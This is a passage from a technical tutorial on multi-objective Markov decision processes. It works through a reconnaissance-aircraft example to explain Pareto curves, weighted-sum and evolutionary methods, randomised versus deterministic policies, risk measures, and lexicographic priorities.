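2. Take two neighbouring points and choose the weighting that gives them equal scores.
3. Optimise that weighting. If some policy scores higher than the two neighbours, add its point between them. Otherwise the line between the neighbours is an edge of the curve.
4. Repeat until no edge moves, or until the remaining gap between the known points and the limiting lines is below a chosen tolerance.

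On the reconnaissance mission, this takes seven rounds:

| Round | Weight on acquisition | Weight on survival | Best plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Close twice | New point (0.972, 0.784) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Stay home | New point (0, 1) |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.818 | Standoff twice | New point (0.7375, 0.92625) |
| 4 | 0.378 | 0.622 | Standoff then close | New point (0.9275, 0.855) |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.909 | Stay home, standoff once and standoff twice tie | Edge confirmed |
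| 6 | 0.273 | 0.727 | Standoff twice and standoff then close tie | Edge confirmed |
| 7 | 0.615 | 0.385 | Standoff then close and close twice tie | Edge confirmed |

The weights in the third round come from the first two points. From "stay home" to "close twice", acquisition rises by 0.972 and survival falls by 0.216. The two plans score equally when the weights on acquisition and survival are in the ratio 0.216 to 0.972, or 2 to 9.

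An operator who stopped the program early would still have usable limits. If the survival probability must be at least 0.9, the highest possible acquisition probability is known after two rounds to lie between 0.45 and 0.972. The third round narrows this to between 0.781 and 0.856, and the fourth to between 0.8075 and 0.853. The sixth round lowers the upper limit to 0.8075, which matches the lower limit and is therefore the answer.

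The curve has three straight edges. The exchange rate (the amount of one objective given up per unit gained on the other) is constant along each edge. Each extra image means losing 0.1 of an aircraft between "stay home" and "standoff twice", 0.375 between "standoff twice" and "standoff then close", and about 1.6 between "standoff then close" and "close twice".

If the operator wants a point between two corners, the program randomly picks one of their two plans, once, at the start of the mission. The policy from the linear program randomizes only when the aircraft needs a second pass. In this mission, both methods give the same probabilities of acquisition and survival.

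A conjunctive query often needs only part of the curve. With equal weights, the first optimisation finds "standoff then close", which is enough to answer both of the operator's questions from the previous section. The plan's score rules out 0.9 for both goals, and the plan itself meets 0.9 and 0.85. When the first plan doesn't settle the query, the program looks for a weighting that separates the required point from all the points found so far. Forejt and colleagues choose the weighting with the widest separation, which they found reduces the number of rounds. Numerical queries work in much the same way, but the bound on the open objective rises as the program finds new points.

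### Measured speed and current tools

In 2012 Forejt and colleagues compared their algorithm with an earlier linear-programming implementation by a team that included some of the same people. They ran the tests on a 2.66 GHz computer with 8 GB of memory. Some of the test problems came from verifying systems part by part. These systems were a consensus protocol, in which several processes must agree on a value, and Zeroconf, in which devices on a network choose their own addresses. Other problems involved scheduling tasks, forming teams of agents and managing a device's power.

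They reported speed-ups of up to about 150 times on numerical queries. The largest was on a consensus model with 61,017 states, where linear programming took 144 seconds and the weighted method took 0.87 seconds. On one Zeroconf model, the weighted method was only about three times faster. Linear programming ran out of memory on a consensus model with 181,129 states, while the weighted method handled a scheduling model with 2.46 million states. Computing the full curve for the scheduling model took almost an hour and a half.

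These results show why verification tools moved to value iteration, but they do not establish how the methods compare today, because linear-programming software and computers have changed since 2012 and the tests covered only a few families of models.

The 2012 version of the weighted method required expected totals without a time limit to be either all maximised or all minimised, because value iteration can give wrong results when positive and negative rewards accumulate indefinitely. Value iteration also usually stops when the values change little from one update to the next, which does not prove that they are close to correct. Interval iteration avoids this problem by tracking a lower and an upper bound on each state's value and stopping only when the two nearly meet. Storm offers interval iteration and can also compute with exact fractions, which is slower.

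PRISM and Storm both build their curves from weighted sums. The most recent comparison of their limits in this literature comes from *Evolutionary-Guided Synthesis of Verified Pareto-Optimal MDP Policies* (Gerasimou, Cámara and colleagues, 2022), presented at a 2021 conference. At that time, Storm accepted at most three objectives in a Pareto query, and neither tool could draw a curve for several objectives while also enforcing a separate constraint. An operator might want, for instance, the trade-off between acquisition and survival among plans that average no more than 1.2 passes. One workaround is to treat the number of passes as a third objective, compute the three-dimensional surface and keep the part that meets the constraint, but this requires computing a much larger surface than the operator needs.

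### How large a curve can become

The reconnaissance mission's curve has four corners, but Etessami and colleagues prove that some models with $n$ states and only two goals have curves with $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ corners. The $\Omega$ means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, so the number of corners eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$. For example, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is 65,536 when $n$ is 16 and about 69 billion when $n$ is 64. No algorithm can list that many corners in polynomial time, however it chooses its weights.

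Their proof starts from the known result that in some road networks where every road has two costs, such as time and money, the trade-off between the two total costs has this many corners. Etessami and colleagues turn each junction into a state and each road into an action. Taking a road leads to the next junction with probability one half, and to a red or a blue end state with small probabilities that depend on the road's two costs. They choose these probabilities so that the chance of ending in red falls in proportion to the route's first cost, and the chance of ending in blue in proportion to its second. Every corner of the road trade-off then becomes a corner of the Pareto curve.

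An approximate curve takes much less time to compute. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, Etessami and colleagues define it as a set of attainable points such that every attainable point $r$ satisfies $r \leq (1+\varepsilon)\,t$ for some point $t$ in the set. When the number of goals is fixed, a computer can find such a set in time polynomial in the size of the model and in $1/\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two plans are enough for the reconnaissance mission. Multiplying the values of "standoff twice" by 1.1 gives (0.811, 1.019), which covers every point on the curve with acquisition up to 0.811. "Standoff then close" covers the rest. An operator may still find this approximation too loose, because it lets "standoff twice", which loses about 7% of aircraft, stand in for "stay home", which loses none. The definition limits the relative error in the probability of success, and when success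 is likely, a small relative error can correspond to a large change in the probability of failure. If losses matter most, an absolute tolerance is easier to interpret. Forejt and colleagues used one of $10^{-4}$ for their curves.

Real models may be far from the worst case. In the 2012 tests, the weighted method needed between 2 and 11 points for each two-goal curve. Adding a third goal to the team-formation models raised the number of points from 6 or 7 to between 57 and 61. For the largest of these models, with 907,993 states, the time rose from about 13 seconds to 142. With three goals, the program has to cover a surface rather than only examine edges between neighbouring points, and each further goal adds another dimension.

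### Several budgets at once

A plan can meet a limit on expected fuel use and still sometimes run out of fuel. An operator with a fixed supply would instead set a goal such as obtaining the image with at most 10 units of fuel and within 30 minutes.

The simplest approach is again to add counters to the state, here for the remaining fuel and time. With $n$ states and budgets $b_1, \dots, b_m$, the enlarged model has on the order of $n \times (b_1+2) \times \dots \times (b_m+2)$ states, because each counter can hold any whole number from zero to the full budget, or show that the budget has been exceeded. The six states of the reconnaissance mission become 6 × 12 × 32 = 2,304. A model with 10,000 states and the same two budgets would grow to almost 4 million.

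Storm can avoid storing the enlarged model by treating each combination of remaining budgets as a separate small problem. It solves these in order, starting with the smallest budgets. Remaining budgets never increase, so when Storm reaches a combination, it has already solved every combination that can follow. It can discard old results once nothing else depends on them. The weighted-sum algorithm repeats this sequence for each weighting.

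This saves a lot of memory when budgets are large, although enlarging the model can be faster when they are small. Each added budget still multiplies the number of combinations. Numerical errors can also build up from one small problem to the next, so the program has to solve each one more precisely than the final answer requires.

### Evolutionary search

Gerasimou and colleagues' program EvoPoli uses an evolutionary algorithm to search among deterministic policies. It represents each policy as a list of actions, one for each state where there is a choice. It starts with 100 lists and creates new ones by swapping sections between pairs and making random changes. A model checker calculates the values of every new policy, and the program discards those that break a constraint or that another policy dominates. The search can therefore handle any mixture of constraints and objectives that the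 model checker can evaluate.

One of their test models described a robotic lander for an icy ocean world, developed from a NASA project. The lander chooses where to dig and where to dump the rubble, aiming to collect scientifically valuable samples and save energy. The three versions of the model had between $10^{72}$ and $10^{138}$ deterministic policies. EvoPoli examined 5,000 of them in each run, and average running times ranged from 11 minutes on the smallest version to over 4.5 hours on the largest.

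Without constraints, PRISM and Storm could also solve the problem. EvoPoli's sets of policies scored significantly better than theirs on all three quality measures, including hypervolume, the area or volume of the region that the listed points dominate. Gerasimou and colleagues conclude that their approach produces better Pareto fronts.

That conclusion depends on what the operator will do with the list. A model checker can leave out the points between corners because choosing randomly between the corner plans achieves them. Hypervolume does not count the points achieved this way. On the reconnaissance mission, with hypervolume measured from (0, 0), the four corner plans score 0.880. Adding "standoff once" and "close then standoff" raises the score to 0.892, although neither plan lies above the curve. The area under the full curve, including random choices, is 0.916. A longer list may well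 help an operator who will accept only deterministic plans, but a higher score does not show that the model checker missed part of the curve.

EvoPoli also cannot show that its search is complete. The values it reports for each policy are as reliable as the model checker's, but it provides no bounds that rule out better policies. Since the true curves were unknown, Gerasimou and colleagues judged the results against the best policies from all their runs combined. The huge number of policies does not by itself rule out exact methods, because value iteration works through states and actions without enumerating whole policies.

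### Learned approximations

Value iteration becomes impractical when there are too many states. For example, the state of Ant, a commonly used simulated four-legged robot, consists of 27 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just ten intervals would produce $10^{27}$ states. For systems like this, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy from experience or recorded data.

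In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a single neural network to cover a range of trade-offs. The network takes the robot's state and a set of preference weights and outputs a short sequence of actions. Changing the weights is supposed to move the robot's behaviour along the Pareto curve, so the operator does not need a separate policy for each point.

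The training data came from 1.8 million recorded demonstrations on six simulated robot tasks, each with two or three objectives. Yang and colleagues removed 30% of the data, leaving gaps in the range of preferences, to test whether the network could handle trade-offs it had not seen. They trained it first on all the remaining data, including poor demonstrations, and then only on demonstrations that few or no others dominated.

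The network had a higher hypervolume than MODULI, the leading earlier method, on 11 of the 12 tests that used expert demonstrations. Over all 36 comparisons in the study, however, the median gain in hypervolume was only 0.98%, while the median improvement in how evenly the points covered the curve was 29%. The network mostly filled gaps between known trade-offs and pushed the curve outwards very little. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the data, which limits how good the learned policies can be.

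The network learned something that carried over to preferences it had not been trained on. On the simulated Hopper robot, its hypervolume for those preferences was 19.5 million, compared with 9.1 million for a network trained from scratch on a small amount of data for them. Giving the pre-trained network that same training reduced its hypervolume slightly, to 18.9 million.

Learning-based methods lack most of the guarantees of exact methods. The best demonstrations in a data set may be far from the best possible behaviour, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training fronts do not imply true optimality. These methods also have no equivalent of the limiting lines in the weighted-sum algorithm, so an operator cannot tell how much better another policy might be.

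Setting the weights also does not guarantee the corresponding trade-off. Yang and colleagues measure the match on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the achieved trade-off lies in a direction unrelated to the reference one. Their final network scored at least 0.92 on 11 of the 12 expert tests, but 0.56 on one of the Hopper tests. It had scored 0.92 on that test before the second stage of training, which slightly improved its hypervolume there but made it much less responsive to the requested preferences.

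A learned policy's results are also usually estimates from trial runs. If such a policy gave the reconnaissance aircraft a survival probability of 0.855, estimating that figure to within 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 4,800 simulated flights. The operator would have to repeat these flights for every setting of the weights being considered.

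## Randomised plans and missions flown only once

The best plan for a survival requirement of 0.9 is randomised. After a failed standoff pass, the aircraft goes in close with probability 7/19 (about 0.37). This raises acquisition to 0.8075, compared with 0.7375 for "standoff twice", the best deterministic plan.

Five of the seven plans lie on the curve, and every other point on it needs a random choice between two of them. Etessami and colleagues give a smaller example, a single choice among three actions with two targets. The first action can reach only the first target, with probability 0.6. The second can reach only the second target, with probability 0.8. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. If the controller must reach the second target with probability at least 0.65, the only single action that suffices is the second, which never reaches the first target. An even draw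 between the second and third actions also meets the requirement, reaching the first target with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.65.

A randomised plan has to draw between neighbouring corners of the curve, as Roijers and colleagues point out. Choosing between the first and second actions with equal probability gives only 0.3 and 0.4, which is worse on both objectives than always taking the third.

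Very little randomness is needed. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) proves that with $d$ objectives, drawing at random from at most $d+1$ deterministic policies can achieve any attainable combination of expected values exactly, provided that every policy has finite expected values. Two policies are enough for a point on a two-goal curve. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a similar result for a controller that draws actions during the mission instead of drawing a policy before it. With one constraint, some optimal policy uses at most one more action than a deterministic policy would. The reconnaissance plan fits this result, since its only extra action is the close second pass.

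### When the plan must also remember

Memoryless policies are enough when each goal is to reach an end state, but not when the vehicle can reach one target and then continue to another. An aircraft sent to photograph several sites has to remember which ones it has photographed, and with ten sites there are 1,024 possibilities. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) note in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that the memory required can grow exponentially with the number of targets. Goals of revisiting places forever can require both memory and random choices, as in the two-place process described earlier.

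Memory can also replace randomisation. In one of Delgrange and colleagues' examples, a deterministic controller waits $k$ steps before acting, and chance events in its surroundings lead it to one goal with probability $0.5^k$ and to the other goal otherwise. It needs $k$ memory states to count the steps. A randomised controller gets the same result without counting by choosing at random with the same odds.

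### Plans that no weighting selects

No other deterministic plan dominates "close then standoff", but it lies below the curve, so no weighted sum selects it. It gains 0.0125 in acquisition over "standoff then close" and loses 0.059 in survival, so it scores higher only if an image is worth more than 4.72 aircraft. It scores higher than "close twice" only if an image is worth less than 0.375 aircraft. No value satisfies both conditions. Optimisation researchers call such a solution unsupported.

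"Close then standoff" has an acquisition probability of 0.94 and a survival probability of 0.796. An operator who needs that acquisition probability and is willing to pick a plan at random can choose "close twice" with probability 0.28 and "standoff then close" otherwise, which raises survival to 0.835 and saves about 39 aircraft over a thousand missions. An operator who won't randomise has to fly "close then standoff", because the only other plan that meets the requirement, "close twice", loses more aircraft.

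A planner that searches only with weighted sums would never return the right plan for this operator. One remedy is to use the Chebyshev function, described by Roijers and colleagues, which scores a plan mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is 0.972 for acquisition and 1 for survival, and a shortfall in acquisition counts six times as much as one in survival, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.204 for "close then standoff", 0.216 for "close twice" and 0.267 for "standoff then close". The planner would therefore choose "close then standoff", the unsupported plan. Every undominated plan is the best by this measure under some set of weights.

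Roijers and colleagues draw a general conclusion that they believed was new. A planner needs the full list of undominated policies only if the user rules out random choices and may judge results by something other than a weighted sum. Otherwise, the corners are enough.

### What it costs to rule out draws

The loss from using a deterministic plan depends on the survival requirement. At a requirement of 0.855, "standoff then close" is the best plan and a random draw adds nothing. If the operator raises the requirement to 0.86, the best deterministic plan becomes "standoff twice", and acquisition drops from 0.9275 to 0.7375. With a draw, it drops only to 0.914. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) measured the loss on test problems in which the controller cannot fully observe the state, and found it negligible in most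 instances but substantial in some.

Ruling out randomisation also makes the computation much harder. With a fixed number of goals, checking whether some policy meets a set of bounds takes polynomial time. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the same question for deterministic memoryless policies is NP-complete, even with two goals, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

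The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a given total. For example, suppose the numbers are 4, 7 and 9, which sum to 20, and the desired total is 10. The corresponding process moves to one of three states with probabilities 4/20, 7/20 and 9/20, and in each state the controller sends it to either a red or a blue end state. A deterministic policy that reaches each colour with probability 0.5 would have to pick out numbers that add up to 10, which is impossible here. A randomised policy can reach each colour with probability 0.5 by tossing a fair coin in each state. Finding a deterministic policy is therefore at least as hard as solving the subset-sum problem.

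To search among deterministic policies, Delgrange and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They add to the expected action counts of the previous section one variable $a_{s,\alpha}$ for each action $\alpha$ in each state $s$, with

$$a_{s,\alpha}\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{\alpha} a_{s,\alpha}=1,\qquad 0\le y_{s,\alpha}\le V_s\,a_{s,\alpha},$$

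where $V_s$ is a number at least as large as any count possible in $s$. Exactly one action per state has $a_{s,\alpha}=1$, and the last condition sets the counts of all the others to zero. In the reconnaissance mission, this excludes the solution that splits the second pass between standoff and close.

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in Storm on 13 families of models, many with more than $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic memoryless policies. A model of an uncrewed aircraft with about 200,000 states took 400 seconds when they approximated the curve to within 1% of each objective's range, and 5,799 seconds at 0.1%. A version with twice as many states took almost an hour at 1% and exceeded the two-hour limit at 0.1%. The number of states did not reliably predict running time, since a three-goal scheduling model with only 117 states took 34 minutes at 1%.

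An approximate answer can be easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) considers missions with a fixed number of steps and one limit on expected cost. Its algorithm comes as close as desired to the best deterministic policy, which may depend on the past, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the inverse of the permitted error. The method does not extend to several such limits or to a limit on the probability of exceeding a budget, where even approximation is provably intractable.

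### Whether an operator should accept a draw

McMahan argues against random policies because people need to be able to predict and trust an autonomous system, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Delgrange and colleagues add that random behaviour is hard to reproduce, which makes faults harder to find, and that manufacturers want every copy of a product to have the same design.

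Randomised plans also raise an ethical objection. Roijers and colleagues discuss treatment plans that balance relief of symptoms against side effects. A random plan might give one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next patient no relief and no side effects. The averages across patients could look excellent even though both patients would have reason to complain.

The reconnaissance operator has a similar difficulty. The 0.9 survival probability is an average over flights with different draws. If the aircraft needs a second pass and the draw selects a close one, its chance of surviving from that point is 0.8, against 0.95 for a standoff pass. If it is then lost, the operator has to explain why this aircraft went in close when another in the same situation would not have. The operator can accurately answer that the choice was random, but a commander or an inquiry may not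 accept that.

Defenders of randomised plans reply that the random draw only adds one more source of chance to a mission that already has many. Before take-off, the aircraft's probability of returning is 0.9, whether the uncertainty comes from the defences or from a random number generator. If the operator set the requirement as a limit on a fleet's average losses, the randomised plan meets it and provides more images than any deterministic plan that also meets it.

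Such an operator may not need random numbers. A fixed rota could make 7 of every 19 second passes close and the other 12 standoff. The long-run averages would be the same, and the operator would know in advance which flights would take the greater risk. However, a rota is predictable, which can be dangerous. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) gives two practical reasons for choosing routes at random: it makes interception harder, and it reduces congestion by spreading traffic. The reconnaissance model leaves out the first benefit because its defences never learn from earlier flights. If real defences do learn, the model underestimates the value of random plans.

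Much of the disagreement is about when the requirement has to hold. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies limits that must still hold after every history the controller can reach, and proves that at least one optimal policy is then deterministic. This is because each possible result of a random draw must satisfy the limit by itself, so the controller can take the best one. If the reconnaissance aircraft must have at least a 0.9 chance of getting home both before take-off and after a failed first pass, a close pass is never allowed and "standoff twice" is optimal. This requirement is more natural for a single flight whose operator must answer for each decision, although it reduces acquisition by 0.07.

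### The value of an average and the average value

The draw became useful because the operator set a limit on an average. Someone flying one mission may care instead about how good its outcome is likely to be. Let the vector $\mathbf{G}$ hold the totals for each objective on one run, and let the utility function $u$ give the value of a set of totals to the user. There are two ways to combine them:

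$$\text{SER: } u\big(\mathbb{E}^{\sigma}[\mathbf{G}]\big),\qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

Scalarised expected returns averages the totals over all runs and then applies the utility function $u$ to the average. Expected scalarised returns applies $u$ to the totals from each run and then averages the results. The two criteria agree when $u$ is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can favour different policies.

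Roijers and colleagues give an example, simplified here by leaving out discounting. One action yields (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, another always yields (1, 1), and utility is the product of the two numbers. The first action averages 1.5 on each objective, so its value under SER is 2.25, compared with 1 for the second. But every run of the first action has a utility of zero, so its value under ESR is 0, and the second action is better under ESR.

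*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends scalarised expected returns (SER) when the same user runs a policy many times and the results accumulate, and expected scalarised returns (ESR) when there are only a few runs or each run affects a different person. Its example for SER is a daily commute, where early arrivals can make up for late ones, and its example for ESR is a medical treatment that a patient undergoes only once.

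Under ESR, the operator doesn't need to choose a plan at random before take-off. The expected utility of choosing at random between two plans is a weighted average of their expected utilities, so it cannot exceed that of the better plan. An operator who can say how good each of the four endings of the reconnaissance mission is will always have a deterministic plan at least as good as any random one. Random plans are useful when the operator can't or won't put values on the endings and sets limits on the averages instead.

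ESR may require more memory, however. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, utility is the smaller of two totals, and the last action can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). A controller that has (3, 3) so far should take (4, 4) and finish with a utility of 7. One that has (5, 0) should take (0, 5) and finish with a utility of 5, because the other action would leave it with 4. The right action depends on the totals so far, so the planner has to add them to the state.

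If the utility function is unknown, average outcomes are not enough to rule out policies. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) argues that a choice made only once, such as what kind of power station to build, requires considering the full distribution of outcomes. Its dominance test is based on stochastic dominance. For a single quantity, one policy stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given threshold, and more likely for at least one threshold.

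### Percentiles and the worst cases

Flight time shows how much an average can hide. Suppose the aircraft can fly home by three routes, all free of risk.

| Route home | Time in minutes (probability) | Mean | Chance of 45 minutes or less | 90th percentile | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25 (0.8) or 60 (0.2) | 32 | 0.8 | 60 | 60 |
| Coastal | 30 (0.95) or 120 (0.05) | 34.5 | 0.95 | 30 | 75 |
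| Inland | 40 (1) | 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Each of the three summary measures of time (mean, 90th percentile and mean of the worst 10%) is lowest for a different route. If utility is 1 for arriving within 45 minutes and 0 otherwise, SER gives all three routes a score of 1, because their mean times are all below 45 minutes. ESR gives them 0.8, 0.95 and 1. None of the routes stochastically dominates another, so a planner without the operator's utility function would have to keep all three.

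A percentile objective limits how often a quantity may miss a threshold. If $T$ is the flight time, the requirement

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(T\le 45)\ge 0.9$$

excludes the direct route but allows the other two. Once the state records the time used, this is an ordinary reachability objective, and the planner can combine it with others as before. A draw may then be useful again. Main and Randour describe a commuter who can cycle or take a train that is often delayed by a strike. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 minutes with probability above 0.9 and to average less than 27 minutes. No deterministic plan does both. A draw does, between always waiting for the train and trying the train twice before cycling.

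Percentile objectives ignore how badly the remaining cases turn out. The coastal route meets the 45-minute requirement easily, but one flight in twenty takes two hours, which might exhaust the fuel. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this by averaging the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a cost $X$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\min_{t}\Big\{\,t+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

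For the coastal route with $\alpha=0.1$, the minimum is at $t=30$, where the formula gives 30 + 10 × 0.05 × 90 = 75 minutes. Of the worst tenth of flights, half take two hours and half take 30 minutes.

Randomising between plans affects CVaR differently from the mean. Choosing between the inland and direct routes with equal probability gives a mean of 36 minutes, halfway between their means, but a CVaR of 60 minutes, the same as always flying direct, because the 60-minute flights still fill the whole worst tenth. The attainable combinations of mean and CVaR therefore need not form a convex set, and a weighted-sum search can miss some of the best ones. For a fixed $t$, the quantity in braces in the formula is an ordinary expected cost, so a planner can get around this by solving a standard problem for each of many values of $t$ and keeping the lowest result.

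Choosing a route at random before take-off cannot reduce CVaR below that of the best single route, but this does not hold for every risk measure. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012), which applies risk measures one step at a time, observes that a randomised policy may be strictly better than any deterministic one.

The order of operations also matters when measuring risk across several objectives. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats SER and ESR as special cases of a wider choice of whether to measure the risk on each objective and then combine the results, or combine the objectives first and then measure the risk. If the late flights are not the ones that burn the most fuel, separate CVaRs for time and fuel together describe a flight worse than the typical bad one.

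An operator can also require that no flight exceeds the budget. With 100 minutes of fuel, that excludes the coastal route. Although stricter, this requirement can be easier to compute with. McMahan's approximation method for deterministic policies works for a limit that must hold with certainty but not for one that must hold with, say, 95% probability.

### One flight or a season of flights

For a single aircraft, the survival probability describes the whole distribution of losses. Over several missions, the chance of heavy losses matters separately from the expected loss. If the operator flies ten independent missions with "standoff twice", the expected loss is 0.74 aircraft and the chance of losing three or more is 0.032. With "standoff then close", the expected loss roughly doubles to 1.45, but the chance of losing three or more rises about fivefold, to 0.167.

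Drawing a plan once for a series of missions gives the same point on the Pareto curve as drawing afresh for each mission, but a higher risk of losing several aircraft. The random plan with a survival probability of 0.9 loses one aircraft in ten missions on average. The chance of losing three or more is 0.070 if the operator draws afresh for each mission and 0.082 if the operator draws once and uses the chosen plan for all ten.

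In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that many problems involve several timescales at once, and that neither SER nor ESR is sufficient for them. Their example is a firm that assigns three employees to three tasks involving toxic substances. In their model, harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. Leaving aside random variation, the most skilled employee receives 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily danger level but adds up to 525 over 30 days. The other two would receive 28 and 56 in a single day on that task. A schedule based only on daily doses would leave the skilled employee there all month, and one based only on monthly totals might expose the others to a dangerous dose in a day.

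Mertens and colleagues report that optimising for all the timescales together produces different schedules from optimising for any one of them. They give a simplified example and call for new methods, but do not provide a general algorithm. Still, a fleet operator may well want to limit both the risk to each flight and the unit's losses in a month, while meeting a long-run target for images. A Pareto curve of expected values directly represents only the long-run target.

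## Turning a risk priority into a plan

An operator might tell a planner that "survival comes first". To follow that instruction, the planner needs a rule for choosing one point on the Pareto curve, but the instruction is consistent with several rules.

| Reading of "survival comes first" | Plan | Acquisition | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | Stay home | 0 | 1 |
| Strict order with a tolerance of 0.1 | Draw between "standoff twice" and "standoff then close" | 0.8075 | 0.9 |
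| Survival of at least 0.85 | Draw between "standoff then close" and "close twice" | 0.931 | 0.85 |
| Survival has three times the weight of acquisition | Standoff twice | 0.7375 | 0.92625 |
| Survival has twice the weight of acquisition | Standoff then close | 0.9275 | 0.855 |

An operator could reasonably mean any of these, and the chance of an image ranges from zero to 93%.

### Strict orders and tolerances

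Under a strict, or lexicographic, order, the planner maximises survival and uses acquisition only to break ties. Only staying at base gives a survival probability of 1, so there is no tie and the chance of an image does not affect the plan. If acquisition comes first, the planner chooses "close twice", again without a tie. A strict order works better when many plans tie for the best value on the first objective. If the first objective were to stay out of restricted airspace, for example, many routes might be certain to achieve it, and the planner could use the other objectives to choose the best of them.

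A strict order differs from a very large weight on survival. Under a weighted sum, the aircraft also stays home from this mission if an image is worth less than a tenth of an aircraft. But an operator who values an image at 0.05 aircraft would fly a safer mission that risked only 0.01 aircraft per image, while a strict order would rule out that mission too. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single numerical reward can represent a person's preferences, so the planner has to compare ordered lists of values.

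A tolerance relaxes the order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as a series of filters. Let $J_1, J_2, \dots$ be the objectives in order of priority and $\Pi_0$ the set of all policies. Each filter keeps the policies that come within $\varepsilon_i$ of the best value still available:

$$\Pi_{i}=\Big\{\sigma\in\Pi_{i-1} \;:\; \max_{\sigma'\in\Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\sigma')-J_i(\sigma)\;\le\;\varepsilon_i\Big\}.$$

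When every $\varepsilon_i$ is zero, this reduces to the strict order. With a tolerance of 0.1 on survival, the first filter keeps every policy with a survival probability of at least 0.9. The second filter then selects the randomised plan from the previous section, which has an acquisition of 0.8075.

The order of the goals matters much less with a tolerance. If acquisition comes first with a tolerance of 0.1, it must be at least 0.872, and survival can then reach about 0.876. The results of the two orders differ by about 0.065 in acquisition and 0.024 in survival, while the two strict orders give opposite ends of the curve. The size of the tolerance therefore deserves at least as much thought as which goal comes first.

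Some algorithms apply the tolerance at each decision rather than to the mission as a whole. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one such method, lexicographic value iteration, provably finds the desired policy if the tolerances are suitably chosen, but that those tolerances are generally too tight to express what users want. Small losses add up over a mission, so a total tolerance of 0.1 spread over a hundred decisions allows a loss of only about 0.001 at each.

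### Thresholds

A tolerance limits how much worse a result may be than the best possible one, while a threshold sets how good it must be. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* illustrates a tolerance with a traveller who accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. A traveller with a threshold would instead set a latest acceptable arrival time.

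In the reconnaissance mission, a tolerance of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9 give the same plan because the best possible survival probability is 1. If a commander orders the aircraft to make at least one pass, the best survival probability drops to 0.95. The same tolerance of 0.1 then allows survival to fall to 0.85, and acquisition rises from 0.8075 to 0.931, even though the order removed only an option that the operator was not going to use. With a threshold of 0.9, acquisition stays at 0.8075.

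Unlike a tolerance, a threshold can be impossible to meet. For example, no plan achieves a survival probability of 0.96 if the aircraft must make a pass.

A planner can convert one form into the other by computing the best attainable value and subtracting the threshold from it. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a more general conversion by Pineda and colleagues, which turns an MDP with constraints into a sequence of strict-order problems with tolerances.

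The result of a threshold depends heavily on the number chosen:

| Minimum survival | Best acquisition | Best deterministic plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stay home |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | Standoff once (0.5) |
| 0.9 | 0.8075 | Standoff twice (0.7375) |
| 0.85 | 0.931 | Standoff then close (0.9275) |
| 0.8 | 0.962 | Standoff then close (0.9275) |
| 0.75 | 0.972 | Close twice (0.972) |

People tend to choose round numbers for thresholds. Here, moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 changes acquisition by 0.3075, while moving it from 0.85 to 0.8 changes it by only about 0.03. An operator who picks a threshold before seeing the curve can't know how much acquisition they are giving up.

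"Survival comes first" can also mean that when the planner can't meet both requirements, it should relax the one on acquisition before the one on survival. If the operator asks for 0.9 on both objectives, which no policy can achieve, the planner keeps survival at 0.9 and accepts a lower value for acquisition. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* notes that constrained MDPs don't rank their constraints by importance. A planner based on a constrained MDP could only report that the requirements conflict.

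### Weights and their switching points

In a weighted sum, only the ratio of the weights affects the choice of plan. If $w_1$ is the weight on acquisition and $w_2$ the weight on survival, then $r = w_1/w_2$ is the value of an image measured in aircraft. The best plan changes where $r$ equals the exchange rate along an edge of the curve:

| Value of an image, in aircraft | Acquisition weight, if the two weights add up to 1 | Best plan |
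|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Below 0.09 | Stay home |
| 0.1 to 0.375 | 0.09 to 0.27 | Standoff twice |
| 0.375 to about 1.6 | 0.27 to 0.61 | Standoff then close |
| Above about 1.6 | Above 0.61 | Close twice |

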